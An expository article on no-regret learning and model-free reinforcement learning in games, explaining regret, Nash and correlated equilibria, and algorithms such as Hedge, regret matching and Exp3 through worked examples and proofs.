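# No-regret learning and model-free reinforcement learning in games: how repeated play leads to equilibrium

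## What do regret, equilibrium and "model-free" mean?

No-regret learning is a family of methods for playing the same game many times. A player using one of these methods adjusts its choices from round to round so that, in the long run, it earns about as much as it would have by always playing its best single action. If every player learns this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player can gain by being the only one to deviate. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Model-free reinforcement learning does this without using or trying to work out the rules that generate the rewards. The two subjects have separate origins, but both are often used in programs that learn poker, Stratego and other games by self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves or learners of the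 same kind.

### A small game

In a normal-form game all the players choose an action at once, and the joint choice fixes everyone's payoff. With two players the whole game fits in a table. Here is one in which the column player pays the row player the number in the chosen cell, and collects when the number is negative:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

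This game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A general-sum game does not have this restriction, so its players' interests may partly coincide, as when two drivers must agree on which side of the road to drive on.

Top offers the largest payoff, but a row player who always picks Top will soon face an opponent who always picks Right, and will lose 1 a round. Always picking Bottom loses the same amount once the opponent switches to Left. The row player can do better with a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities from which it draws its action. Suppose it picks Top with probability p. On average it earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. A sensible opponent will choose the column with the smaller of these numbers, so the row player should make the smaller one as large as it can. The first expression rises with p and the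 second falls, so the best p is where they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, where the row player averages 1/5 against either column. The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so by the same arithmetic the column player should pick Left with probability 2/5, which holds the row player to an average of 1/5 whatever it does.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, states the general fact behind this calculation. Let the row player use probabilities $x_i$, the column player probabilities $y_j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the payoffs. Then

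$$\min_j \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j a_{ij}y_j .$$

The left side is the payoff the row player's strategy guarantees, and the right side is the most the column player's strategy can concede. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a pair of mixed strategies that makes the two sides equal. Their common value is called the value of the game, which here is 1/5.

### Regret

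In repeated play the same players face the same table round after round, and each can adjust to what it has seen. Regret measures how much better a player could have done. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers a learner that plays n rounds; $u_a^i$ is what action a would have paid in round i, and $a^i$ is the action the learner actually took. Its external regret per round is

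$$\max_a\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(u_a^i-u_{a^i}^i\big),$$

the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. The other players' moves stay as they were, although real opponents might well have reacted to a change. Plain "regret" usually means this quantity.

Swap regret allows a finer kind of second thought. The player may replace each action, wherever it played it, with another of its choice. Writing f for a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, swap regret per round is

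$$\max_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(u_{f(a^i)}^i-u_{a^i}^i\big).$$

Ten rounds of the two-by-two game are enough to separate the two measures. Say the players landed on the four cells this many times:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 2 |

The row player earned 2 − 4 − 3 + 2 = −3. Its opponent chose Left four times and Right six times, so playing Top throughout would have earned 8 − 6 = 2, and playing Bottom throughout would have earned −4 + 6 = 2. External regret is therefore 5 in total, or 1/2 per round. In the five Top rounds, the row player earned −2, where Bottom would have earned 3. In the five Bottom rounds, it earned −1, where Top would have earned 4. Swapping Top and Bottom in every round would have gained 10, so swap regret is 1 per round. External regret is only half as large because it compares the player's earnings with those from playing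 a single row throughout.

The column player earned 3, while its best fixed column (Right) would have earned 0. Its external regret is therefore negative, which can happen when a player adapts well. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) points out that swap regret is never negative, because leaving every action unchanged is one of the permitted swaps.

A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. Total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A no-regret algorithm has to randomise. If the row player follows a deterministic rule, an opponent who can predict its moves can answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and the row player loses 1 every round. Against any mixture of Left and Right, at least one of the two rows would have averaged 1/5 or more, so the row player's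 regret is always at least 6/5 per round. Hartline gives the general version of this argument.

How hard it is to learn also depends on what the player sees. Suppose the row player picks Top, the column player picks Right, and the row player loses 1. Under full feedback, the row player also learns that Bottom would have earned it 1. Under bandit feedback (named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine), it sees only the −1, so it must sometimes try an action just to find out its payoff. In either case the learning can be uncoupled, meaning no player's update uses the other players' payoff functions. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies a stricter version, "radically uncoupled" learning, in which the players also cannot see one another's strategies or share random numbers.

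### Equilibrium, with and without a referee

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The two mixed strategies above form one. When the column player puts 2/5 on Left, Top and Bottom both give the row player an expected payoff of 1/5, so switching gains nothing. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one in a general-sum game is a complete problem for the complexity class PPAD, and researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Hartline adds that people cannot find these equilibria if algorithms cannot.

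Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. It drops the requirement that players choose their actions independently. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) explains it through a referee, who draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from its instruction while the others obey theirs. A traffic light works roughly this way. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition, in which each player must decide whether to obey or commit to one fixed action before hearing its instruction, and no player gains by committing.

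All these notions have approximate versions, which matter in practice because learning never arrives exactly. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, from 2023, gives a compact one: its ε-correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions such that, for every player i and every swap rule φ,

$$\mathbb E\,[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\,[u_i(\varphi(a_i),a_{-i})]-\varepsilon .$$

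Here $a_i$ denotes player i's action and $a_{-i}$ the other players' actions. The equilibrium is exact when ε = 0. If φ must send every action to the same replacement, the inequality defines an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players also draw their actions independently, it defines an ε-Nash equilibrium. Swap regret and external regret consider these same deviations, but over past rounds instead of the referee's draws. This is why theorems can connect low regret to equilibrium.

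Hartline separates Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks each sign with probability 1/3, so a third of rounds are ties and each player averages −2. A referee who draws evenly from the six pairs of unequal signs raises that average to 0. A player told "paper" knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal probability. Switching to either of those signs would risk a tie, so the player does best to obey, and this is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the referee instead uses only two pairs, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, with equal probability. Obeying still averages 0, while always playing rock averages 0, paper −7/2 and scissors −5/2. Neither player gains by committing to one sign in advance,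 so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "paper" knows that the other has scissors and would do better by playing rock.

In two-player zero-sum games most of these distinctions disappear. The three notions agree on the payoffs and on how often each player uses each action, but they can differ on the joint play, so Hartline's statement that they are equal there is not quite right. For example, two players of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie pays nothing, could always show the same sign, each sign a third of the time. Neither would gain by committing to a fixed sign, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each player's own frequencies are those of the Nash equilibrium. But the two are not choosing independently, and a player told "rock" would switch to paper.

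Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium by how much best-responding opponents can gain against it. For two players in a zero-sum game, it is the gap between the two sides of Robinson's inequality (some authors halve it). If both players of the two-by-two game toss a fair coin, the row player averages 1/4. The row player could raise that to 1/2 by switching to Top, and the column player could cut it to 0 by switching to Right, so the exploitability is 1/2. At the equilibrium it is zero. Low exploitability limits what an opponent can gain, but it doesn't mean a strategy takes full advantage of a weak opponent. If the column player always chooses Left, the equilibrium strategy still earns only 1/5 a round, while Top would earn 2.

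The choice of strategy to measure also matters. A row player who picks Top in two of every five rounds, on a fixed schedule, has an average strategy with zero exploitability, but anyone who knows the schedule can beat the player in every round. The average iterate is the average of all strategies so far, and the last iterate is the strategy in use now. A claim that a learning rule "converges" may refer to either.

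### Games with more than one move

Poker is easier to describe as an extensive-form game than as a table. An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves, possibly with chance events and hidden information. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as all the deals in which the player's own cards and the betting are the same and only the opponent's cards differ. A strategy must use the same probabilities at every position in an information set. The two-by-two game can also be written as a tree in which the row player moves first and the column player then moves without having seen that choice, so the column player's two positions form one information set. If the column player could see the choice, that set would split in two and the row player's value would fall from 1/5 to −1.

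A Markov game, or stochastic game, moves between states. In each state, all the players act at once, and their joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is a repeated normal-form game. A policy gives the probabilities of a player's actions in each state (or, more generally, after each history). The value function V(s) is a player's expected total reward from state s onwards under given policies, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the player first takes action a. If the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision process, as Yorulmaz and colleagues explain. If the others are also learning, that process keeps changing while the player learns it.

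Q-learning is the best-known way to estimate Q from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner updates its table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The step size α sets how far one observation moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The usual proof that the table converges assumes that reward and transition probabilities do not change over time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), this assumption fails when several players learn at the same time.

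### What counts as a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is a representation of the environment's rules, meaning the probabilities of the next state and the rewards. "Model-based" can mean three things. The designer may give the program the rules, as with chess or the payoff table above. The program may estimate the rules from data, for instance by visiting each cell of an unknown table many times and averaging the payments. Or it may search at decision time, looking ahead through possible continuations before it moves. These features can occur together or separately. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has the rules and searches with them. Someone who solves the two-by-two game on paper uses the rules beforehand, and during play needs only a way to draw Top with probability 2/5.

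A model-free learner updates its policy or values directly from the moves and rewards it has experienced. It may still do all its training on a simulator, including millions of games of self-play under known rules. A poker simulator contains the deck, the legal bets and the payoffs, but Rawat stresses that a learner is still model-free if it treats the simulator as a black box and uses only its output. A simulator that can restart from any position helps more than ordinary play from the beginning, but less than having the probabilities written out. This difference affects the sample complexity, the number of plays or observed transitions a method needs to reach a given accuracy.

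The line between model-free and model-based learning is not perfectly sharp. Full feedback often comes from someone looking up payoffs in the payoff table, and a player that does this itself is using the rules of the game, so bandit feedback fits model-free learning better. Minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning for zero-sum games, is also hard to classify. People call it model-free, but it keeps an estimate for every joint action, and in a game with one state and no weight on the future, those estimates are an estimate of the payoff table.

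### Origins

The oldest of these learning rules is fictitious play, which George W. Brown described in a 1949 RAND Corporation report. Each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Brown had the players update in turn, a detail that Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found had dropped out of the later literature. Robinson proved in 1951 that the procedure finds the value of any finite two-player zero-sum game, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley produced a general-sum game with three actions each in which the frequencies never settle. Fictitious play also fails to keep regret low against every opponent, because it is far too predictable. James Hannan solved this problem in 1957 by having the player respond to a smoothed version of the record. David Blackwell obtained the same guarantee from a 1956 theorem about steering the long-run average of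 a vector of payoffs into a chosen set, a method that Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) later generalised in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*. Hannan wrote cryptically and few people noticed his work; Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, recount how computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s. Michael Littman extended Q-learning to Markov games in 1994 with minimax-Q, which he tried on a simulated soccer game. Rawat reports that ordinary Q-learning won none of its games against an adversarial challenger, while minimax-Q won 37.5%. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* brought the two lines of work together. Its players know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, not even how many opponents they have, yet their long-run play approaches correlated equilibrium.

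## Why does low regret for every player lead to an equilibrium?

Regret describes a record of past play, whereas an equilibrium is a set of strategies or a distribution over joint actions. Averaging over the rounds connects the two. A record of T rounds gives each player's average strategy (how often it used each action) and the empirical distribution (how often each joint action occurred). If every player's regret is low, these frequencies come close to satisfying the conditions for an equilibrium. The type of equilibrium depends on the game and on the kind of regret. The proofs are short and hold no matter how the players chose their actions.

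### Zero-sum games with two players

Suppose two players have played the two-by-two game from the previous section 1,000 times, and landed on the four cells this often:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 162 | 258 |
| **Bottom** | 218 | 362 |

The row player earned 324 − 258 − 218 + 362 = 210, or 0.21 a round. The column player chose Left 380 times and Right 620 times, so the row player would have earned 140 by always playing Top and 240 by always playing Bottom. Its average regret is therefore (240 − 210)/1000 = 0.03. The column player lost 210. The row player chose Top 420 times and Bottom 580 times, so the column player would have lost 260 by always playing Left and 160 by always playing Right. Its average regret is therefore (210 − 160)/1000 = 0.05.

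The row player's average strategy puts 0.42 on Top, and the column player's puts 0.38 on Left. The best response to the column player's average earns the row player 0.24, and the best response to the row player's average holds the row player to 0.16. The gap, 0.08, equals the sum of the two regrets.

This happens in every two-player zero-sum game. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies and $u$ for the row player's average payoff. A fixed row earns the same total against the actual sequence of columns as it would against their average, so

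$$R_{\text{row}}=\max_i\sum_j a_{ij}\bar y_j-u,\qquad R_{\text{col}}=u-\min_j\sum_i a_{ij}\bar x_i .$$

Adding the two regrets cancels $u$:

$$R_{\text{row}}+R_{\text{col}}=\max_i\sum_j a_{ij}\bar y_j-\min_j\sum_i a_{ij}\bar x_i .$$

The right side is the exploitability of the average strategies. If both regrets go to zero, so does the exploitability, and the average strategies approach Nash equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this identity in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) to show that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges in zero-sum games.

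The identity applies only to the sum, so a player's gain from deviating can exceed its own regret. If the two players drew independently from their average strategies, the row player would earn 0.198 a round. It could gain 0.042 by deviating, which is more than its regret, and the column player could gain 0.038. Neither gain can exceed 0.08, because both are non-negative and they add up to 0.08. A negative regret also counts towards the sum. In the ten-round example of the previous section, the regrets were 0.5 and −0.3 a round, so the exploitability of the average strategies was 0.2.

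A player with low regret averages at least close to the value of the game, whether or not its opponent learns. The value here is 0.2, so some row always earns at least 0.2 against the column player's average play. A row player with regret 0.03 must therefore have averaged at least 0.17.

### A proof of the minimax theorem

The same reasoning proves the minimax theorem if a no-regret algorithm exists. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives such a proof. The easy direction is that the row player cannot guarantee itself more than the lowest payoff the column player can hold it to. The proof must then show that these two numbers are equal.

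Let the row player use a no-regret algorithm that plays the mixed strategy $x^t$ in round t and has average regret at most $\Delta_T$ after T rounds. Give the column player every advantage: it sees $x^t$ before it moves, and picks the column $j_t$ that is worst for the row player. Freund and Schapire have the row player minimise a loss; with payoffs instead, their argument runs

$$\begin{aligned}
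\min_y\max_i\sum_j a_{ij}y_j
&\le \max_i\sum_j a_{ij}\bar y_j\\
&\le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i a_{ij_t}x_i^t+\Delta_T\\
&=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\min_j\sum_i a_{ij}x_i^t+\Delta_T\\
&\le \min_j\sum_i a_{ij}\bar x_i+\Delta_T\\
&\le \max_x\min_j\sum_i a_{ij}x_i+\Delta_T .
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because $\bar y$ is only one of the strategies the column player could use. The next line is the regret bound, and the equality follows from how the column player picks its column. The inequality after that holds because the column player can do no better with one column for all rounds than with a new choice each round. The last inequality holds because $\bar x$ is only one of the row player's strategies. As $T$ grows, $\Delta_T$ goes to zero, so the two ends of the chain must be equal in the limit.

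Freund and Schapire derive the regret bound directly from how their algorithm updates its weights, one for each row. The bound doesn't rely on the minimax theorem, so the argument isn't circular. The proof also produces usable strategies, since each player's average comes within $\Delta_T$ of guaranteeing the value of the game. The column player's average uses at most T columns, however many the table has.

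### Coarse correlated equilibrium in any game

With more players, or with interests that are not opposed, the useful object is the empirical distribution. Let $z(a)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the joint action was $a$. Player i's average regret for not having always played action k is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_i(k,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big]=\sum_a z(a)\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$

The two sides are the same sum, grouped by round on the left and by joint action on the right. The right side is also what player i would gain by committing to k in advance when a referee draws joint actions from $z$. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing to an action, so $z$ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. The 1,000 rounds above form a 0.05-coarse correlated equilibrium because ε depends on the largest of the players' average regrets, not their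 sum.

No actual referee is necessary. We can reproduce the distribution by picking a past round at random and telling each player what it did in that round.

Any bound on the players' regret therefore also bounds the distance of their average joint play from coarse correlated equilibrium. For example, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, keep each player's total regret below a constant under full feedback, so this distance falls in proportion to 1/T. The argument requires every player's regret to be measured on the same joint actions. This holds automatically when players update simultaneously, but Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, point out that it is unclear how far the result extends to players who update in turn.

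### Correlated equilibrium

For correlated equilibrium, each player's rounds have to be sorted by the action it took. Restrict the sum above to the rounds in which player i played j:

$$D_i(j,k)=\sum_{a:\,a_i=j}z(a)\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big].$$

This is the average gain from replacing j by k wherever j occurred. It is also the gain from playing k whenever the referee's instruction is j. Player i's swap regret is the sum of these gains over all j, with the best k chosen for each j. So if no player's swap regret exceeds ε, the empirical distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium. In the earlier ten rounds, the row player's external regret was 1/2 and its swap regret was 1, so the empirical distribution is a 1/2-coarse correlated equilibrium but only a 1-correlated equilibrium.

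*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* also proves the converse: if the empirical distributions approach the set of correlated equilibria, the positive parts of all these conditional regrets must vanish. The distributions can approach the set without settling at one point in it. Under the paper's learning rule, a player switches actions only if it has positive regret for the action it last played. If the empirical distribution enters the set and stays there, all regrets are zero, so everyone repeats the same action for ever and the limit is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Otherwise, the distribution keeps leaving the set, by smaller and smaller amounts.

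In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) reached correlated equilibrium by a different method. Each player forecasts the opponent's next action and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that over the rounds in which a player gave Left a probability of 30%, the opponent chose Left about 30% of the time, and similarly for every other forecast.

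In the two-by-two game, Top is a best response when the probability of Left is at least 2/5. A row player following Foster and Vohra's procedure therefore plays Top only in rounds where its forecast of Left is at least 2/5. If the forecasts are calibrated, the actual frequency of Left in those rounds matches the average forecast in the long run. That average is also at least 2/5, so switching from Top to Bottom in those rounds would have gained nothing. The general proof works because the forecasts to which an action is a best response always form a convex set, meaning any average of them is also in the set.

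Calibrated forecasts may not lead to equilibrium if the way players break ties changes over time. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both players always forecast a 50% chance of heads, so either side is a best response, and both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player loses every round. Always showing heads would have raised that player's average from −1 to 0, so the record of play is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra exclude such cases by requiring a tie-breaking rule that does not change over time.

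### Why the zero-sum argument does not carry over

In a general-sum game, low regret does not guarantee that the players' average strategies form even an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the previous section's variant of rock-paper-scissors, for example, a tie gives each player −6. If the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each averages 0 and has zero external regret. Each player's average strategy is half paper and half scissors. If they instead draw independently from these average strategies, they tie half the time and earn an average of −3 a round, and either could raise its average to 0 by switching to rock.

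The zero-sum proof worked because the payoffs $u$ and $-u$ cancelled for every joint action, leaving an expression that contained only the two average strategies. When the payoffs do not cancel, part of what the players earned may come from correlation between their actions, which each player's separate action frequencies do not capture. Adding players causes a similar problem even if all payoffs still sum to zero, because with three players, the best response to the other two depends on their joint play. Any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

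Players' actions can still be correlated over many rounds even if each player randomises independently within a round. For example, two drivers who both keep left on odd days and right on even days act independently given the date, but their choices match every day. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure* makes the same point about learning, where all the players observe a common history that can coordinate them without anyone intending it. Foster and Vohra's converse result is that, in almost every game, suitable calibrated forecasts can lead to any given correlated equilibrium, so calibration alone cannot single out the Nash equilibria.

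The conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in $z$, so, like regret, they can be averaged over rounds. Nash equilibrium also requires $z$ to be a product of independent strategies, and an average of products is usually not a product.

### How weak a coarse correlated equilibrium can be

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. Low regret does not rule out such actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example based on a coordination game with worse copies of its actions added. In a version with numbers, two friends each choose café A or café B, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Each café also has a second entrance, A⁻ or B⁻, which leads to the same room but charges 0.4. Whatever the other friend does, A is better than A⁻ by 0.4, and so is B than B⁻.

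If the friends alternate, both using A⁻ one day and both using B⁻ the next, each averages 0.6. A friend who always went to A for free would have met the other only half the time and averaged 0.5, and the same is true of B. Both friends therefore have an external regret of −0.1, so their play is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium even though it uses only strictly dominated actions. This works for any charge up to 0.5.

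Swap regret captures this waste, because the player would have gained 0.4 every day by playing A instead of A⁻ and B instead of B⁻. In general, if a player uses a strictly dominated action in a fraction w of the rounds, and another strategy always yields at least d more, the player's swap regret is at least wd. A correlated equilibrium gives strictly dominated actions zero probability.

The café example shows behavior that low external regret permits, but an actual learner may not behave that way. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study two-player games in which the learners choose only among actions with positive regret whenever they have any. If such a player's largest regret is below ε, every action it considers is within ε of the best response to the opponent's average play. Once ε drops below 0.4, the player considers neither paid entrance. These learners therefore behave more and more like fictitious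 play with small errors, and they stop using strictly dominated actions.

They still do not always reach a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's three-action game, where fictitious play never settles, their average strategies end up either at the Nash equilibrium or on a six-sided cycle around it.

### Potential games

Learning has stronger guarantees in some general-sum games, such as potential games. These games have a single function Φ of the joint action, called the potential, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is itself a potential. Congestion games, where drivers choose among roads that slow down as they fill up, are also potential games. Whenever a player gains by changing only its own action, Φ rises too, so improvements by different players all increase the same function.

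The café game is a potential game, with Φ equal to the value of meeting minus both friends' entrance fees, so low external regret does not guarantee Nash equilibrium even in potential games. A proof of convergence must use other properties of the algorithm. For the learners described above, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player potential games the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. The average payoffs also approach Nash payoffs, whereas two players using fictitious play can miss each other in every round while their separate frequencies look like an equilibrium.

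Anagnostides and colleagues give a rate, and their result concerns the strategies the players are using rather than averages. They study regret matching, which plays each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignores actions whose total is negative. A variant called regret matching+ also resets negative totals to zero after every round. Suppose the players of a potential game use this variant and update in turn, with a player updating only if it could gain more than ε. Then they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within

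$$1+\frac{(m\,\Phi_{\text{range}})^2}{\epsilon^4}$$

rounds, where m is the largest number of actions any player has and $\Phi_{\text{range}}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of Φ.

The proof relies partly on low regret to bound the number of rounds before play reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each update raises Φ by at least the square of the player's possible gain, divided by the player's total accumulated regret. That total is at most $m\sqrt T$ after T rounds, so T rounds without reaching an ε-Nash equilibrium would raise Φ by at least $\epsilon^2\sqrt T/m$. Φ cannot rise by more than its range, which gives the bound on T. If regret could grow in proportion to T, the same argument would give only an exponential bound.

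Resetting the negative totals is essential for reaching a Nash equilibrium quickly in some games. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games with two players and a common payoff in which plain regret matching needs a number of rounds exponential in m, or worse, to get near a Nash equilibrium. The players must move through a sequence of gradually better joint actions. While they play one joint action, the actions needed later in the sequence build up large negative regrets, and plain regret matching will not try those actions until their regrets rise above zero. Each step takes longer than the one before. The players' average joint play still gets within ε of coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², as the general theorem guarantees.

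The 1/ε⁴ rate also holds for simultaneous updates if the game is symmetric and all players start from the same strategy. Without symmetry, simultaneous players need suitably chosen initial regrets to match that rate, and the proven rate for the ordinary version is only 1/ε⁸. The equilibrium they find may also be poor, since a joint action that no single player can improve on need not be the best for the group. The players must also see the payoff that every action would have given; Anagnostides and colleagues leave open the case of bandit feedback.

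## How can a player keep its regret low when it sees only its own payoffs?

The theorems in the previous section show that low regret leads to equilibrium, but not how to achieve low regret. A player who sees the payoff every action would have given can do so with a little arithmetic after each round. A player who sees only the payoff it received can estimate the payoffs of the other actions and apply the same arithmetic to the estimates. With K actions, this takes roughly K times as many rounds to get regret equally low.

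### Hedge

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights or exponential weights, gives every action a weight that depends exponentially on its record, and plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. The mathematics is simplest with losses between 0 and 1. In the two-by-two game, add 1 to each payoff and divide by 3, so that 2, 1 and −1 become 1, 2/3 and 0, and let the loss be 1 minus the result. If $L_{t-1}(a)$ is the total loss that action a would have suffered in the first t − 1 rounds, Hedge plays a in round t with probability

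$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(b)}} .$$

The learning rate η controls how strongly the player reacts to the record. In the 1,000 rounds of the previous section, always playing Bottom would have earned the row player 100 more than always playing Top, so Top's total loss was 100/3 higher. With η = 0.037, Hedge would play Bottom in the next round with probability 0.77. With η = 1, it would almost certainly play Bottom, making the player nearly as predictable as in fictitious play.

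The proof that regret stays low follows the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_a e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$, which starts at K. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes its change over one round as

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(a)}\;\le\;1-\eta\sum_a p_t(a)\ell_t(a)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_a p_t(a)\ell_t(a)^2 .$$

Here $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss of action a in round t, so the middle term contains the player's expected loss. Whenever the player expects a large loss, the sum of the weights shrinks a lot. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best action, so the player cannot lose much more than that action would have. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds shows that the player's expected regret is at most

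$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t,a}p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)^2+\frac{\ln K}{\eta} .$$

The sum is at most T because no loss exceeds 1, so setting η = $\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$ keeps the regret below $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. In the two-by-two game, this bound is 0.11 per round in the original payoffs after 1,000 rounds and 0.011 after 100,000. A player who doesn't know T in advance can guess it, then double the guess and restart whenever play reaches that many rounds. This increases the bound only by a constant factor.

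No algorithm can do much better than Hedge against arbitrary payoffs. Suppose every action's loss in every round is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Any learner has an expected loss of T/2, but the luckiest of the K actions will have lost about $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ less, as Seldin explains. Hedge's bound is only twice as large as this gap. Regret can grow much more slowly when all the players use suitable learning rules of the same kind, because their payoffs are then more predictable. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) gives an example.

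### Regret matching

Regret matching, which the previous section described for potential games, does without a learning rate. If $R_{t-1}(a)$ is the player's total regret so far for not having always played a, and $[x]_+$ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the player chooses a with probability

$$p_t(a)=\frac{[R_{t-1}(a)]_+}{\sum_b[R_{t-1}(b)]_+},$$

and may choose anything if no regret is positive. After the same 1,000 rounds, the row player's regret is −70 for Top and 30 for Bottom, so it plays Bottom for certain.

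The proof bounds the sum of the squares of the positive regrets. In each round, an action's regret changes by its payoff minus the player's expected payoff. These changes average to zero when weighted by the player's probabilities, which are proportional to the positive regrets, so the cross terms cancel when we expand the squares. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the sum therefore grows by at most K per round. After T rounds it is at most KT, so no action's regret exceeds $\sqrt{KT}$. This bound is weaker than Hedge's when there are many actions.

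Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure for reaching correlated equilibrium uses a similar rule. A player who last played action j switches to action k with probability proportional to its positive regret for not having played k in place of j, and otherwise repeats j.

### Estimating the payoffs the player does not see

Both rules need the payoff of every action. Under bandit feedback, a player could average the payoffs it has received from each action, but these averages may be misleading because the opponents may have played differently when it tried each one. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use importance weighting instead. If the player chose action a with probability p(a) and received the payoff x(a), it sets

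$$\hat x(a)=\frac{x(a)}{p(a)},$$

and sets the estimates for all other actions to 0. An action that the player takes a quarter of the time gets four times the credit when the player takes it. Averaged over the player's own random draw, the estimate is exactly right:

$$\mathbb E[\hat x(a)]=p(a)\cdot\frac{x(a)}{p(a)}+\big(1-p(a)\big)\cdot 0=x(a).$$

This holds no matter how the opponents choose, as long as they cannot see the current draw before they move. But the estimate varies a lot. The average of its square is x(a)²/p(a), so its variance is x(a)²(1/p(a) − 1). If an action has a payoff of 1 and a 1% chance of being played, its estimate is 100 when it is played and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 99.

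Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is Hedge run on such estimates. Suppose the row player of the two-by-two game has both probabilities at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. It draws Top, the column player chooses Left, and the payoff of 2 becomes 1 after rescaling. The estimates are 1/0.5 = 2 for Top and 0 for Bottom. Top's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.1\times2}=1.22$, so its probability rises to 1.22/2.22, or about 0.55. Under full feedback, Hedge would have used the true payoffs of 1 and 0, and Top's probability would have risen to 0.525. If the player had drawn Bottom, its rescaled payoff would have been 0 and both probabilities would have stayed at 0.5. Exp3's change is about twice as large as Hedge's, but it happens only when the player draws Top, which is half the time.

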